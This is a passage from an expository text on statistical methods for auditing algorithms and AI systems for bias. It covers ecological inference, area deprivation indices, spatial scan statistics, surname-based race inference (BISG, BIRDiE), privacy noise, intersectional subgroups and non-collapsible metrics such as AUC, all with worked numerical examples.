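with w now standing for everyone who isn't Black. But rates can vary from place to place for other reasons. Suppose urban counties are 30% Black and rural ones 10%, and 51% of urban users and 50% of rural users are amplified whatever their race. The slope is then 1 ÷ 20 = 0.05, about what the audit found, without any racial gap in any county. Belli and colleagues name the difference between urban and rural counties as a plausible confounder that they did not control for. The error can also run the other way. As with Robinson's immigrants, Black users could do worse than their neighbours in every county while the slope across counties stayed positive.

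Belli and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for individual users. They note that a county could have a larger than average Black population and many amplified users, but in principle none of those amplified users might be Black. The Duncan-Davis limits show when that is possible. At least 150 of the 550 amplified users must be Black in the county that is 60% Black, but there could be none in a county that is 40% Black with the same share of users amplified. Even these limits assume that Black people make up the same share of a county's Twitter users as of its population, and the team did not adjust for any difference. Some people may also have logged in mostly from a library or workplace in another county.

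### Poor people outside poor areas

The Twitter team had no individual records to compare with their county figures, but some health researchers have both kinds of data. An *area deprivation index* scores each neighbourhood on census measures such as poverty, schooling and overcrowding. An auditor who doesn't know patients' incomes might use the score for each patient's address instead.

Cottrell, Hendricks and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Community-Level and Patient-Level Social Risk Data*, checked one such index against what 36,578 patients at US community health centres had reported about food, housing and money. They counted a census tract, a small area used for official statistics, as deprived if its score was in the worst quarter nationally. Of the 10,858 patients who reported at least one problem, 4,342 (40%) lived outside the deprived tracts. Of the 25,719 who reported none,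 14,681 (57%) lived inside them. Using the index to sort patients into those with and without problems would have given the right answer for 48% of them. (The paper's summary gives 42% as the share of patients in need who lived elsewhere, but that is the share of all patients who did.)

Among patients from deprived tracts, 30.7% reported a problem, compared with 28.2% of other patients. If appointment software failed every patient with one of these problems and nobody else, an auditor comparing the two kinds of tract would find success rates of 69.3% and 71.8%. The software would pass comfortably, with an impact ratio of 0.97, despite failing everyone who had a problem.

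The index might do better in the general population, because patients at these centres are disproportionately poor and the clinics chose whom to question. But a larger follow-up in the same network got no better results. *Area-level social determinants of health and individual-level social risks* (Bensken, McGrath and colleagues, 2023) tested three indices on 244,155 patients. The AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient in need scores higher than a randomly chosen patient who isn't, was between 0.47 and 0.49, and random guessing would give 0.5. The indices classified between 63% and 68% of patients correctly, but an auditor who assumed that nobody had a problem would have been right about 75% of them. Health centres used different screening questions, so inconsistent records may explain some of the mismatch.

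Official deprivation indices come with the same warning. According to the *Scottish Index of Multiple Deprivation 2020* (2020), about two in three people on low incomes in Scotland live outside deprived areas. The *English indices of deprivation 2025* (2025) note that deprived areas contain many people who are not deprived, and that many deprived people live elsewhere.

Deprivation indices are useful for describing places. *Estimation of Mortality via the Neighborhood Atlas and Reproducible Area Deprivation Indices* reports that they often correlate with health outcomes as strongly as individual measures of social position. A health authority can reasonably use an index to decide where to open a clinic, but not to identify which patients can't afford food.

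### Where the lines fall

Area figures also depend on how someone divides the map. When Robinson grouped the same people by the Census Bureau's nine divisions instead of by the 48 states, the correlation between immigration and illiteracy went from −0.526 to −0.619. The correlation between being Black and being illiterate went from 0.773 to 0.946, although for individuals it was only 0.203. Geographers call this effect of area size and boundaries on results the *modifiable areal unit problem*.

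Suppose a bank receives 100 mortgage applications from each quarter of a city. It approves 80 in the north-west, 80 in the south-west, 40 in the north-east and 40 in the south-east. The approval rate is 60% in both the north and the south, but 80% in the west and 40% in the east. A bank that could choose the boundaries for its own audit could hide this gap by comparing north with south.

One response is to try many sets of boundaries and average the results. One such method lays many rectangular grids over the map, measures how much the outcome varies between the cells of each grid, and takes the mean. *Auditing for Spatial Fairness* (Sacharidis, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2023) tested this earlier method on two artificial datasets. In the first, every applicant had a 50% chance of success wherever they lived. In the second, people in the left half of the map succeeded twice as often as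 those in the right half. A lower score is supposed to mean more fairness, but the fair data scored 0.0522 and the unfair data 0.0431. The fair data had many thinly populated cells, where a few successes or failures can produce an extreme rate by chance.

### Searching for clusters

Sacharidis and colleagues instead adapted the *spatial scan statistic*, which epidemiologists use to look for outbreaks of disease. For mortgage approvals it works like this:

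1. The auditor chooses a large set of candidate zones, which can overlap and differ in size. In one test the researchers used 2,000 squares, with 20 sizes around each of 100 centres and sides of roughly 10 to 200 kilometres.
2. For each zone, she compares two explanations of the data. One is that a single approval rate applies everywhere. The other is that there is one rate inside the zone and another outside it. The *likelihood* of an explanation is the probability it gives to the outcomes that actually occurred, and she divides the second likelihood by the first.
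3. She keeps the zone with the largest ratio.
4. She leaves all the applicants where they are, shuffles the approvals and rejections among them at random, and searches every zone again for the largest ratio. She repeats this, say, 999 times.
5. She ranks the real result among the shuffled ones. If it is the third largest of the 1,000, the p-value is 0.003, and chance is a poor explanation.

In symbols, let N be the number of applicants and P the number of approvals, with n and p the same counts inside the zone. Write r = P/N for the overall rate, s = p/n for the rate inside and t = (P − p)/(N − n) for the rate outside. The ratio is

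[s^p × (1 − s)^(n − p) × t^(P − p) × (1 − t)^(N − n − P + p)] ÷ [r^P × (1 − r)^(N − P)].

Suppose a bank approves 600 of 1,000 applicants, but only 40 of the 100 in one zone. These outcomes are about 8,400 times as likely if the zone has its own approval rate as they are if it shares one rate with everywhere else. In another zone, the bank rejects all five applicants. This rate is more extreme, but the ratio is only about 100 because a short run of rejections could easily be luck. Unlike a map of approval rates, the method accounts for the number of applicants.

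The shuffling deals with a different problem. An auditor who looks in 2,000 places will find something odd in one of them, but so will a search of shuffled data. Since she compares the best zone in the real data with the best zone in each shuffled set, the p-value already allows for how widely she looked. (Sacharidis and colleagues drew new random outcomes at the overall approval rate instead of shuffling, which serves the same purpose. At one point they also state the decision rule backwards, calling an algorithm fair when the p-value is low, but their results follow the correct rule.)

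They applied the method to 206,418 mortgage applications that Bank of America decided in 2021, of which it approved 62%. On a grid of 100 by 50 cells, 59 cells were significant at the 0.005 level. The strongest result was in northern California, where the bank approved 84% of almost 8,000 applications. By contrast, the averaging method's top 50 cells contained only rejections, with at most five in each. When the researchers searched with the 2,000 squares, they found 700 significant ones and reduced these to 28 that didn't overlap. They also tested a model they had trained to classify crimes in Los Angeles as serious or not. It recognised 58% of serious crimes across the city but only 51% of those in an area of Hollywood.

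A significant zone shows that outcomes differ by place, but it doesn't show why. The mortgage scan took no account of income or credit history, so applicants in northern California may simply have been better off. *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns* (Lettich, Nascimento and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that compares pairs of areas whose residents are similar in legitimate respects but differ in a protected one, such as race. Someone then has to decide what counts as similar. The scan can also miss a harm that doesn't fit the shape of its zones, such as one along a single road, and it will miss a harm spread too thinly to show in any regional total.

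### Where people spend their time

All these methods assign each person to one place, usually home. Lettich and colleagues argue that a model with access to people's movements could also treat them differently based on where they go. In their example, a lender approves 60% of applicants in general but only 40% of those who regularly visit a certain place of worship, a discount supermarket and a particular residential block. Although each place might look unremarkable on its own, a model could infer someone's religion and income from the combination without being given either.

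To look for such patterns, they record where each person stays within 50 metres for at least 10 minutes. They divide the map into cells and, for each person, keep the eight cells where that person stopped on the most days. Then they list every combination of cells that at least one person has among those eight, and treat everyone who shares a combination as a group. The scan then works as before, with these groups in place of zones. To reduce the boundary problem, they repeat the process on 40 grids, using eight cell sizes from 50 to 1,000 metres and five positions for each size.

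No suitable real data existed, so the researchers simulated 100,000 people moving around Atlanta for 10 days and built disparities into the outcomes. In the standard set-up, the success rate of about 400 people who visited two particular areas differed from everyone else's by 40 percentage points. With all the grids combined, the method detected a disparity in 99.8% of 1,000 datasets. In those datasets, it found on average 93% of the affected people, but only 19% of the people it flagged were affected. When the gap was 20 points, as in the lending example, it detected the disparity only 45% of the time.

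The choice of boundaries still affected the results. Larger cells generally made it easier to detect a disparity and find the people affected, while smaller cells wrongly flagged fewer people, so no single grid was best for everything. Lettich and colleagues suggest using all the grids to establish whether there is a problem, then coarse grids to find the general area and finer ones to narrow it down. An auditor can use the results to decide where to investigate, but they don't reliably identify the people harmed.

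Such an audit would also need a record of where each person stopped, for how long and on which days. Many people would probably consider that more intrusive than a question about their race, the one fact the Twitter team lacked. Belli and colleagues acknowledge that having the information is the best way to check for bias, but that never collecting it is the best way to prevent its misuse.

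## Auditing without people's race or their individual records

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) explain in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids American lenders to discriminate by race, but the regulation that implements it generally bars them from collecting applicants' race. Mortgages are the main exception, because another law requires lenders to report it. Anyone auditing car loans or credit cards must therefore look for racial gaps in data that don't include race. Insurers are in a similar position, and draft rules in Colorado would let them test their pricing with inferred race.

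Companies also often withhold individual records, citing privacy or trade secrets, and release only totals. An auditor may have to work without either.

### Guessing race from a name and an address

The usual workaround for missing race is *Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding* (BISG), which combines two sets of census figures. For a person with surname s who lives in area g, the probability of belonging to race r is

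P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ [the sum of the same product over all races].

Here P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to race r, and P(g | r) is the share of all people of race r who live in area g. Suppose half the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are white, and a Black American is four times as likely as a white American to live in her area. The probability that she is Black is

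(0.5 × 4) ÷ (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1) = 80%.

The area could still be mostly white, because the country has several times as many white residents as Black ones.

The formula assumes that, within a race, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. That fails when relatives with the same name live near each other, and for broad categories such as "Asian", which covers people of Indian, Chinese and Filipino descent with different surnames and different neighbourhoods. Even so, *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2024) found that the most probable race was correct for about 80% of voters in North Carolina, which records voters' race.

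An auditor can use the probabilities in two ways. *Thresholding* assigns each person one race, either the most probable one or one whose probability exceeds a cut-off. *Weighting* divides each person between races, so the applicant above counts as 0.8 of a Black applicant and 0.2 of a white one.

### How wrong labels shrink a gap

Suppose a lender approves 65% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants. They all live in one area and have one of two surnames. People with the first surname are 70% Black and people with the second are 10% Black, and everyone else is white. Thresholding labels the first group Black and the second white, and the auditor finds these approval rates:

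labelled Black: 70% × 45% + 30% × 65% = 51%,
labelled white: 10% × 45% + 90% × 65% = 63%.

The true gap of 20 points appears as 12 because each labelled group includes some people from the other. In a hiring audit, the measured impact ratio would rise from 0.69 to 0.81, so a system that fails the four-fifths rule would appear to pass it.

Weighting does worse here. If the two surnames are equally common, it gives approval rates of 52.5% and 60%, a gap of only 7.5 points. It accounts for uncertainty about each person's race, but it assigns the same approval rate to everyone with the same surname, whatever their race.

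### How place can enlarge it

In that example, the lender treated wrongly labelled applicants like everyone else of their race. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) shows what happens when the errors depend on where people live. In 2013 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, used BISG to support a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans. Later tests on mortgage data suggested that the method exaggerated racial gaps, and the paper was written to explain the resulting controversy.

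In one of their examples, 100 people live in a rich neighbourhood, 70 from an advantaged racial group and 30 from a disadvantaged one. Another 100 live in a poor neighbourhood, where the proportions are reversed. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one. The true approval rates are 70% for the advantaged group and 30% for the disadvantaged group, a gap of 40 points. But an auditor who labels everyone by the majority in their neighbourhood finds rates of 100% and 0%, because this method counts the 30 approved people from the disadvantaged group as advantaged and the 30 rejected people from the advantaged group as disadvantaged.

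Weighting gives the right answer of 40 points in this case, because the lender treats neighbours alike. Its error depends on how people of different races fare when they have the same surname and address:

error in a group's estimated rate = −(average covariance between belonging to the group and being approved, among people with the same proxies) ÷ (the group's share of the population).

Weighting understates the gap when a lender consistently favours white applicants over Black applicants with the same surname and address, which is the kind of discrimination a fair-lending auditor most wants to find.

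Chen and colleagues tested both approaches on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, for which they knew the applicants' reported race. The public data had no names, so they inferred race from the census tract alone. Thresholding overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, and weighting understated them. The overstatement grew as they raised the cut-off from 50% to 90%, and the share of applicants left without a label rose from 6.5% to 63%. The 90% cut-off keeps only people from tracts where one group makes up over 90% of residents, so the audit leaves out Black applicants from mixed areas.

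### Voters and insurance premiums in North Carolina

Xin and colleagues measured the shrinking and enlarging effects in the same dataset. They took 1,851,858 voters from 100 ZIP codes in North Carolina and gave each one the average monthly car insurance premium for their ZIP code, age group and gender. The premiums were for a standard driver with a clean record, good credit and a 2017 Honda Accord. The researchers then used a version of BISG that also uses first names to label each voter with their most probable race.

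Of the voters labelled Black, 73.9% were Black, and so were 10.7% of those labelled white, which is close to the invented surnames above. (The paper presents 73.9% as the accuracy for Black voters, but its own counts show that the method recognised only 65% of them. It labelled almost a third of Black voters white.)

The table shows how much more each group paid than white voters, in dollars a month. The middle column shows the difference the researchers would expect if the wrong labels only mixed the groups.

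| Group | Reported race | Effect of mixing alone | Inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |
| Other | 2.53 | 1.33 | 2.93 |

Mixing alone would have cut the gap for Black voters by about a third. Instead, the gap measured with inferred race was 29% larger than the real one. It was still about 30% too large after Xin and colleagues adjusted for age, gender and the income, poverty and unemployment of each ZIP code. For Hispanic and Asian voters, the unadjusted gaps were too small.

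The labelling errors were larger in ZIP codes whose racial make-up differed more from the state's, and they were related to the premiums. As in the example of the two neighbourhoods, a Black voter in a mostly white area with cheap insurance is likely to be labelled white, which removes a low premium from the Black average.

Because everyone of the same age group and gender in a ZIP code received the same premium, the study can't show what any particular voter paid. It tests the audit method, and the test is demanding because these prices depend on place by design. But it shows that an auditor can't assume that inferred race gives a cautious estimate.

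### A range instead of a single estimate

One response is to stop trying to estimate a racial gap as a single number. In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) treat the problem as combining two datasets. The lender's data link surnames and addresses to decisions, and census data link surnames and addresses to race, but neither dataset links race to decisions. They prove that the data can't establish the exact size of the gap unless, for practically everyone, surname and address determine either the person's race or the lender's decision.

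The possible values follow from the same reasoning as the Duncan-Davis limits for counties, applied to each surname and address. If a share p of the people with certain proxies get approved and a share q are Black, then the share who are both is

at least max(0, p + q − 1) and at most min(p, q).

If 1,000 people with each of the two surnames applied, the lender approved 51% of those with the first surname, and 70% of them are Black, so between 210 and 510 are both Black and approved. For the second surname, the lender approved 63% and 10% are Black, so between 0 and 100 are both. In total, the lender approved between 210 and 610 of the 800 Black applicants, or 26% to 76%. It approved 1,140 applicants overall, so the approval rate for the 1,200 white applicants is between 44% and 78%. The gap could range from 51 points in favour of white applicants to 32 points in favour of Black applicants.

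Real proxies can leave almost as much doubt. Kallus and colleagues calculated ranges for the racial gap in 14,903 mortgage applications from people earning up to $100,000, using county, income or both to infer race. Every range included both the true gap and zero, so the data couldn't establish which group the lenders favoured. Using both proxies was barely better than using county alone.

The researchers had more success with an algorithm that recommends doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The proxies were variants of two genes that are strongly related to both race and the right dose. Among patients who needed a high dose, the algorithm recommended one less often to Asian patients than to others, and the whole range for this difference was on one side of zero. The comparison between Black and white patients remained unclear even when the researchers added current medications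 to the genetic data.

A wide range is frustrating for a regulator who has to decide whether to act. An auditor needs better proxies or another assumption to narrow it.

### Using surnames to recover the gap

McCartan and colleagues' method, Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE), starts from the BISG probabilities and adds the often plausible assumption that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same area. Weighting, by contrast, assumes that race is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same surname in the same area, which rules out much of the racial disparity an auditor is looking for.

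With the new assumption, the approval rate for each surname is a mixture of the same two unknown rates, b for Black applicants and w for white ones:

0.7b + 0.3w = 51%,
0.1b + 0.9w = 63%.

The only solution is b = 45% and w = 65%, which recovers the true gap of 20 points. Real data contain thousands of surnames and only a few racial groups, so there are far more equations than unknowns. No single set of rates will satisfy them all exactly, so BIRDiE fits a statistical model to them, and the model can let the rates vary by area.

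The researchers tested the method on a million North Carolina voters, using the difference between the shares of Black and white voters registered as Democrats.

| Method | Estimated gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Reported race (true gap) | 54.6 |
| Weighting | 24.1 |
| Thresholding | 32.5 |
| BIRDiE | 48.5 |

BIRDiE removed about 80% of the error that weighting produced. More detailed addresses made little difference to any of the methods, so guessing each person's race more accurately does not make up for a wrong assumption about the outcome.

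The assumption fails if a decision-maker reacts to the names themselves, for example by rejecting applicants whose surnames sound foreign. It can also fail if surnames indicate something else that affects the outcome, such as an immigrant's country of origin. An auditor can't test the assumption directly without people's actual race, but McCartan and colleagues suggest sorting surnames into finer ethnic groups and checking whether the estimate changes. Party registration is a fairly easy case because voters choose their own party. Hiring and lending could be harder because the person making the decision may see the applicant's name.

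A program gives the same decision to any two people with the same inputs, whatever their race, so weighting would be accurate if an auditor could estimate race from all of the program's inputs. But she would need to know the racial make-up of people with each combination of inputs, and census tables can't tell her that because they don't include inputs such as credit histories.

### Three levels of access

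BIRDiE needs a surname, an area and an outcome for each person. Advertising platforms don't give auditors that. An auditor can choose an audience whose race she has inferred, but the platform reports only totals for the people who saw the ad. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2025), in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, found that auditors who ignore errors in the inferred race can miss real bias in delivery. Their correction estimates the error rates in the chosen audience and works out how these carry over to the totals. In simulated ads, it detected bias that the uncorrected figures missed when the sample or the bias was small. (Meta itself uses BISG to estimate who sees certain ads.)

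How much does it matter whether an auditor gets totals or individual records? Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, simulated audits at three levels of access:

- **Totals.** The auditor gets counts of correct and incorrect predictions for each group. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used only such counts to examine the tax authority's software for detecting childcare benefit fraud, and they served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings.
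- **Individual records with the model's outputs.** The news organisation ProPublica had these in 2016 when it examined COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending.
- **Individual records without outputs.** The auditor knows what type of model the organisation uses and its settings, and trains a copy on part of the data.

One dataset covered 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia, and the model predicted who would reoffend within three years. The other covered 221,702 people on low incomes in New York State, and the model predicted who had public health insurance. The researchers trained each model on 70% of the records and audited it for racial gaps on the rest, across 100 random splits. They also made versions of the data with a large racial gap by changing people's recorded race. They used the range of results from complete data as a benchmark, then degraded the data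 and counted how many estimates still fell within that range.

| Data the auditor received | Inside the range, with outputs | Inside the range, without outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of the audit sample | 68% | 68% |
| Weakest predictor missing | 54% | about 25% |
| 1% of values missing for the disadvantaged group | 72% | 25% |
| Synthetic records | 0% to 7% | 0% to 8% |

The first three rows are averages over both datasets and both sizes of gap. For the third row, the researchers deleted values only from the model's five strongest predictors. Missing predictor values affect the audit only if the auditor has to run the model herself, because predictions already in the records don't change.

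Small samples often led to the wrong verdict, although an estimate outside the range doesn't always do so. When the model was biased against Black parolees by 7 points, it appeared biased against white parolees in more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people and in 25% of samples of 500.

Synthetic records, which a program generates to resemble real ones, were the most misleading. One widely used generator, PrivBayes, made the models look fair whether the true gap was large or small. Others showed only part of the gap. Zaccour and colleagues conclude that synthetic data should not replace real data in fairness audits.

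Totals worked surprisingly well. Even after the researchers added moderate random noise to protect privacy, every estimate from the full samples fell inside the benchmark range. They recommend routinely publishing such totals as a first check, alongside fuller access for auditors. Training a copy of the model can also work, but in the parole case the auditor would have needed about 160% more data for reliable results.

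These results apply to finding gaps between groups that the organisation has already recorded and chosen to report. In every simulation the auditor knew each group's race, so errors from BISG would be additional. An auditor can reproduce a gap between two groups almost perfectly from a table of totals, but can't use the table to look for a third group or to find the person with the scanned nursing licence.

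### Noise and minimum group sizes

Even totals can expose people. If a company reports that it had only one blind applicant and rejected 100% of blind applicants, her colleagues may be able to identify her. A common protection is to set a minimum group size and either withhold the results for smaller groups or merge those groups with others.

Suppose a company rejects 20 of its 40 Native American applicants (50%) and 1,000 of its 4,000 white applicants (25%). If each reported group must have at least 50 people, the company might combine the 40 Native American applicants with 360 others, of whom it rejected 90. The combined group's rejection rate is 27.5%, so the reported gap with white applicants is 2.5 percentage points instead of 25.

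*Differential privacy* protects people by adding random noise to the totals, so that the published figures would be almost equally likely with or without any one person's record. The privacy budget, ε, sets the strength of the protection. In the method Zaccour and colleagues used, the average error in each count is 1/ε people, or 20 people when ε is 0.05. An error of 20 changes the white rejection rate by half a percentage point, but it could change the Native American rate from 50% to 0% or 100%.

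In the simulations, too, an ε of 0.05 was enough for reliable estimates with more than 5,000 people, but with 1,000 people the auditor needed about 0.5, which adds a tenth as much noise and so protects privacy less. Zaccour and colleagues warn that small samples are likely when groups differ greatly in size or when an auditor looks at combinations such as race and gender. They recommend that organisations tell auditors the sample size and the privacy budget.

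This affects audits that use US census data. McCartan and colleagues list the Census Bureau's privacy protections as a source of error in BISG, along with the undercounting of minorities and population changes since the last census. They note that a newer version of BISG that allows for such errors can be more accurate for smaller racial groups. Small groups are vulnerable because noise can reduce their published count to zero. If this happens on a block with two Native American residents, P(g | r) is zero for that group, and BISG will give both residents no chance of being Native American, whatever their surnames.

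An auditor can avoid some of this if privacy protections limit what she publishes instead of what she sees. The EU's Digital Services Act takes roughly this approach for the largest online platforms, which must give their auditors the relevant data. Xin and colleagues point to a British proposal for trusted intermediaries, which would hold people's demographic data and run the comparisons without passing anyone's race to the company. Someone would still have to collect the data, and people would have to trust the intermediary with it.

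## Breaking totals down into subgroups, and where that stops

The usual remedy for an average that hides harm is to break it down by subgroup, which an auditor can do if she has individual records that include each person's race and sex. This often works, but the groups soon become too small to measure reliably as she divides them further. Some harms also aren't concentrated in any one group.

Suppose a company uses the same software to screen applicants for two jobs, and two groups each send 100 applicants to each job.

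| | First job | Second job | Both jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A selected | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 120 of 200 |
| Group B selected | 40 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 120 of 200 |
| Impact ratio | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The software fails the four-fifths rule badly in each job, but a vendor that pooled the two jobs' results would report a perfect score. In the first job, an applicant from group B was half as likely to be selected as one from group A, and the success of other group B applicants in the second job did not improve her chances.

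Pooling can also create a gap. Suppose the software selects 80% of applicants for the first job and 40% for the second, and these rates are the same for both groups. In group A, 150 people apply for the first job and 50 for the second. In group B, 50 apply for the first and 150 for the second. Overall, the software selects 70% of group A and 50% of group B, a ratio of 0.71, even though the groups have equal selection rates within each job. An auditor should therefore start by comparing people who compete for the same places, which in hiring usually means looking at one job at a time.

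### Combinations of race and sex

The first table could also describe applicants for a single job, with white applicants as group A, Black applicants as group B, and women and men as the two columns. The selection rate would then be 60% for women, men, white applicants and Black applicants, but the software would select 80% of white women and only 40% of Black women.

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, named this problem after drawing electoral boundaries to favour one party. In their example, a system accepts every Black man and every white woman and rejects everyone else, yet each race and each sex has an acceptance rate of 50%. Such patterns can arise without anyone intending them, and the researchers found similar ones when they applied standard machine learning methods to real data. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence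 (AI)* (2026), follow-up work found that common methods for making models fairer often pass fairness tests on single attributes but fail them on combinations of attributes.

The obvious response is to check every combination, but ten yes-or-no attributes already make 2^10 = 1,024 groups. Kearns and colleagues instead define a family of groups in advance and search it for the worst case. For each group g in the family, let

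α(g) = the group's share of the population,
β(g) = the difference between the group's selection rate and the overall rate.

The system passes if α(g) × β(g) is at most a small number γ for every group in the family. In the example, Black women are 25% of applicants and their rate is 20 points below the overall rate, so the product is 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05. If γ is 0.01, the system fails.

To search the family, the auditor trains a second model to predict the software's decisions from people's protected attributes alone. If it predicts better than a constant guess, the people it expects the software to reject are a group worth checking. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding an unfairly treated group is as hard as finding a rule in the family that predicts somewhat better than guessing. In the worst case, this is computationally infeasible even for simple families, but ordinary learning methods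 often work in practice. In one experiment, the researchers used regression to search all the groups that a weighted sum of 18 protected attributes could define. Such a search can prove that a badly treated group exists, but if it finds none, it may have missed one.

Multiplying by the group's size keeps the auditor from acting on chance results in tiny groups. It also lets a system pass no matter how badly it treats a tiny group. If the software rejected everyone in a group that made up 1% of applicants, the product would be 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006, and the software would pass.

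An auditor also cannot demand equal treatment for every conceivable group. Kearns and colleagues point out that the people a system gets wrong are themselves a group, and any imperfect system is "unfair" to them. The auditor therefore has to choose a fairly simple set of groups to check, without looking at the errors. A search limited to protected attributes would miss the nurse with the scanned licence, whose group is defined by file format.

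An auditor can also search over ordinary characteristics. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) did this for several clinical risk models, repeatedly splitting the patients wherever a model's performance differed most. Most of the resulting groups combined three or more characteristics, such as age, sex and blood pressure. Many of the patterns reappeared in data the researchers had held back. An audit of one characteristic at a time would probably have missed these patterns.

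### Calibration within groups

The same problem affects predicted risks. A score is calibrated if, among people with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20% have the condition. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) gives an example with 50 men and 50 women in which doctors treat anyone whose predicted risk is above 50%.

| Patients | Number | Predicted risk | Actual rate |
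|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 10 | 80% | 40% |
| Women | 40 | 80% | 90% |
| Men | 40 | 20% | 10% |
| Women | 10 | 20% | 60% |

Of the 50 people with a predicted risk of 80%, 40 have the condition, and of the 50 with a predicted risk of 20%, 10 do. The model is perfectly calibrated overall, but its predicted risks are wrong for every group in the table.

A threshold of 50% implies that the harm of treating one person unnecessarily equals the benefit of treating one ill person. The model is therefore worth 40 − 10 = 30 correct treatments overall, while treating everyone or no one is worth 0. For men, however, the model is worth 4 − 6 = −2, so treating none of them would be better. For women it is worth 36 − 4 = 32, but treating all of them would be worth 42 − 8 = 34. Treating all women and no men would therefore serve each sex better than using the model, even though the model is better overall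 than treating everyone or no one.

In 2017, Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed a stricter standard called *multicalibration*. It requires that, for every predicted risk v and every group g in a chosen family,

the actual rate among members of g with predicted risk v ≈ v.

To achieve it, a developer finds a group whose members at some predicted risk have a different actual rate, moves their predictions towards that rate, and repeats until no large difference remains. In the example, the predictions for the ten women at 20% would rise to 60%, and the women would get treatment. As with selection rates, the result depends on which groups are in the family, and the standard allows more error in small ones.

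Few fairness metrics address whether a model leads to better decisions for each group. *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 62 metrics for clinical models. A later version of the review, covered in the trade article *Fairness gaps persist in clinical AI metrics*, identified only one metric that explicitly focuses on clinical usefulness.

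### Metrics that don't add up

Statisticians call a measure *collapsible* if its overall value is a weighted average of its subgroup values. Not all measures have this property. *Reframing Population-Adjusted Indirect Comparisons as a Transportability Problem* (2026) uses the term for treatment effects, but the distinction also applies to audit metrics.

| Metric | What to weight the subgroup values by |
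|---|---|
| Accuracy | Number of people |
| Brier score (average squared error of predicted risks) | Number of people |
| Sensitivity (share of ill people the model flags) | Number of ill people |
| Precision (share of flagged people who are ill) | Number of flagged people |
| Impact ratio | No weights work in general |
| AUC | No weights work in general |

The problem with the impact ratio is that the overall ratio may not be a weighted average of the ratios for each job. The ratio was 0.5 in each of the two jobs but 1.0 overall, and any weighted average of 0.5 and 0.5 is 0.5.

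*Tree-based methods for estimating heterogeneous model performance and model combining* (2025) explains that an analyst can calculate a squared error for one person, but the AUC requires comparing pairs of people, one ill and one healthy, to see which scores higher. A pair may contain people from different subgroups, in which case no subgroup's AUC includes it.

Suppose a hospital has two clinics of the same size, each with equal numbers of ill and healthy patients. In the first clinic healthy patients score 10 and ill ones 11. In the second, healthy patients score 14 and ill ones 15. The AUC is a perfect 1.0 in each clinic. Across the hospital it is 0.75, because whenever the pair is an ill patient from the first clinic and a healthy one from the second, the score puts them in the wrong order. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive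 a Change in Population Mix?*, give the general formula for scores like these:

overall AUC = ½ + ½ × (sum of the squares of each group's share of patients).

With ten clinics of equal size, that comes to ½ + ½ × 0.1 = 0.55, barely better than guessing, even though the score is perfect within every clinic.

Whether this matters depends on how the hospital uses the score. If each clinic keeps its own waiting list, nobody compares patients across clinics, and 1.0 is the right figure. If there is a single list, healthy patients from the second clinic will go ahead of ill patients from the first. A breakdown by clinic would not show this harm. To find it, an auditor can measure how often the score ranks ill people in one group above healthy people in another, which Nathan Kallus and Angela Zhou named xAUC in 2019. For ill patients from the first clinic and healthy patients from the second, xAUC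 is 0.

An overall AUC can also overstate how well a model performs within a subgroup. *Full BLOOD count TRends for colorectal cAnCer deteCtion (BLOODTRACC)* tested models that look for bowel cancer in the trend of a patient's blood tests. Among men in the same age group, the AUC was between 0.54 and 0.63. Among men of mixed ages, grouped by the length of time their tests covered, it was between 0.74 and 0.76 for periods of up to two and a half years. Bowel cancer is more common in older people, so a model can correctly rank many pairs of patients of different ages just by giving the older one a higher score. A doctor deciding which of several 75-year-olds to refer would get much less help from the model than one would expect from the higher figures.

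These effects can change which of two methods looks better. Movahhedrad and colleagues examined 35 ways of estimating whether a language model's answer is wrong, using 11,019 answers to four sets of questions. In 66 of the 595 pairs of methods, one method beat the other on all four sets but lost on some mixture of them. The researchers searched for such mixtures, so the count doesn't show how often these reversals would happen in real use. All 66 reversals disappeared when they adjusted each method's scores to have the same spread in every set.

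### What thirty people can show

Each breakdown leaves fewer people behind each figure. For a selection rate p among n people, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

If the software selects 15 of 30 people in a subgroup, the subgroup's selection rate is 50% ± 18 points, or 32% to 68%. If the most selected group has a rate of 60%, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.53, a clear failure, to 1.13, a gap in the subgroup's favor. An auditor needs four times as many people to halve the margin of error, and about 385 to reduce it to 5 points.

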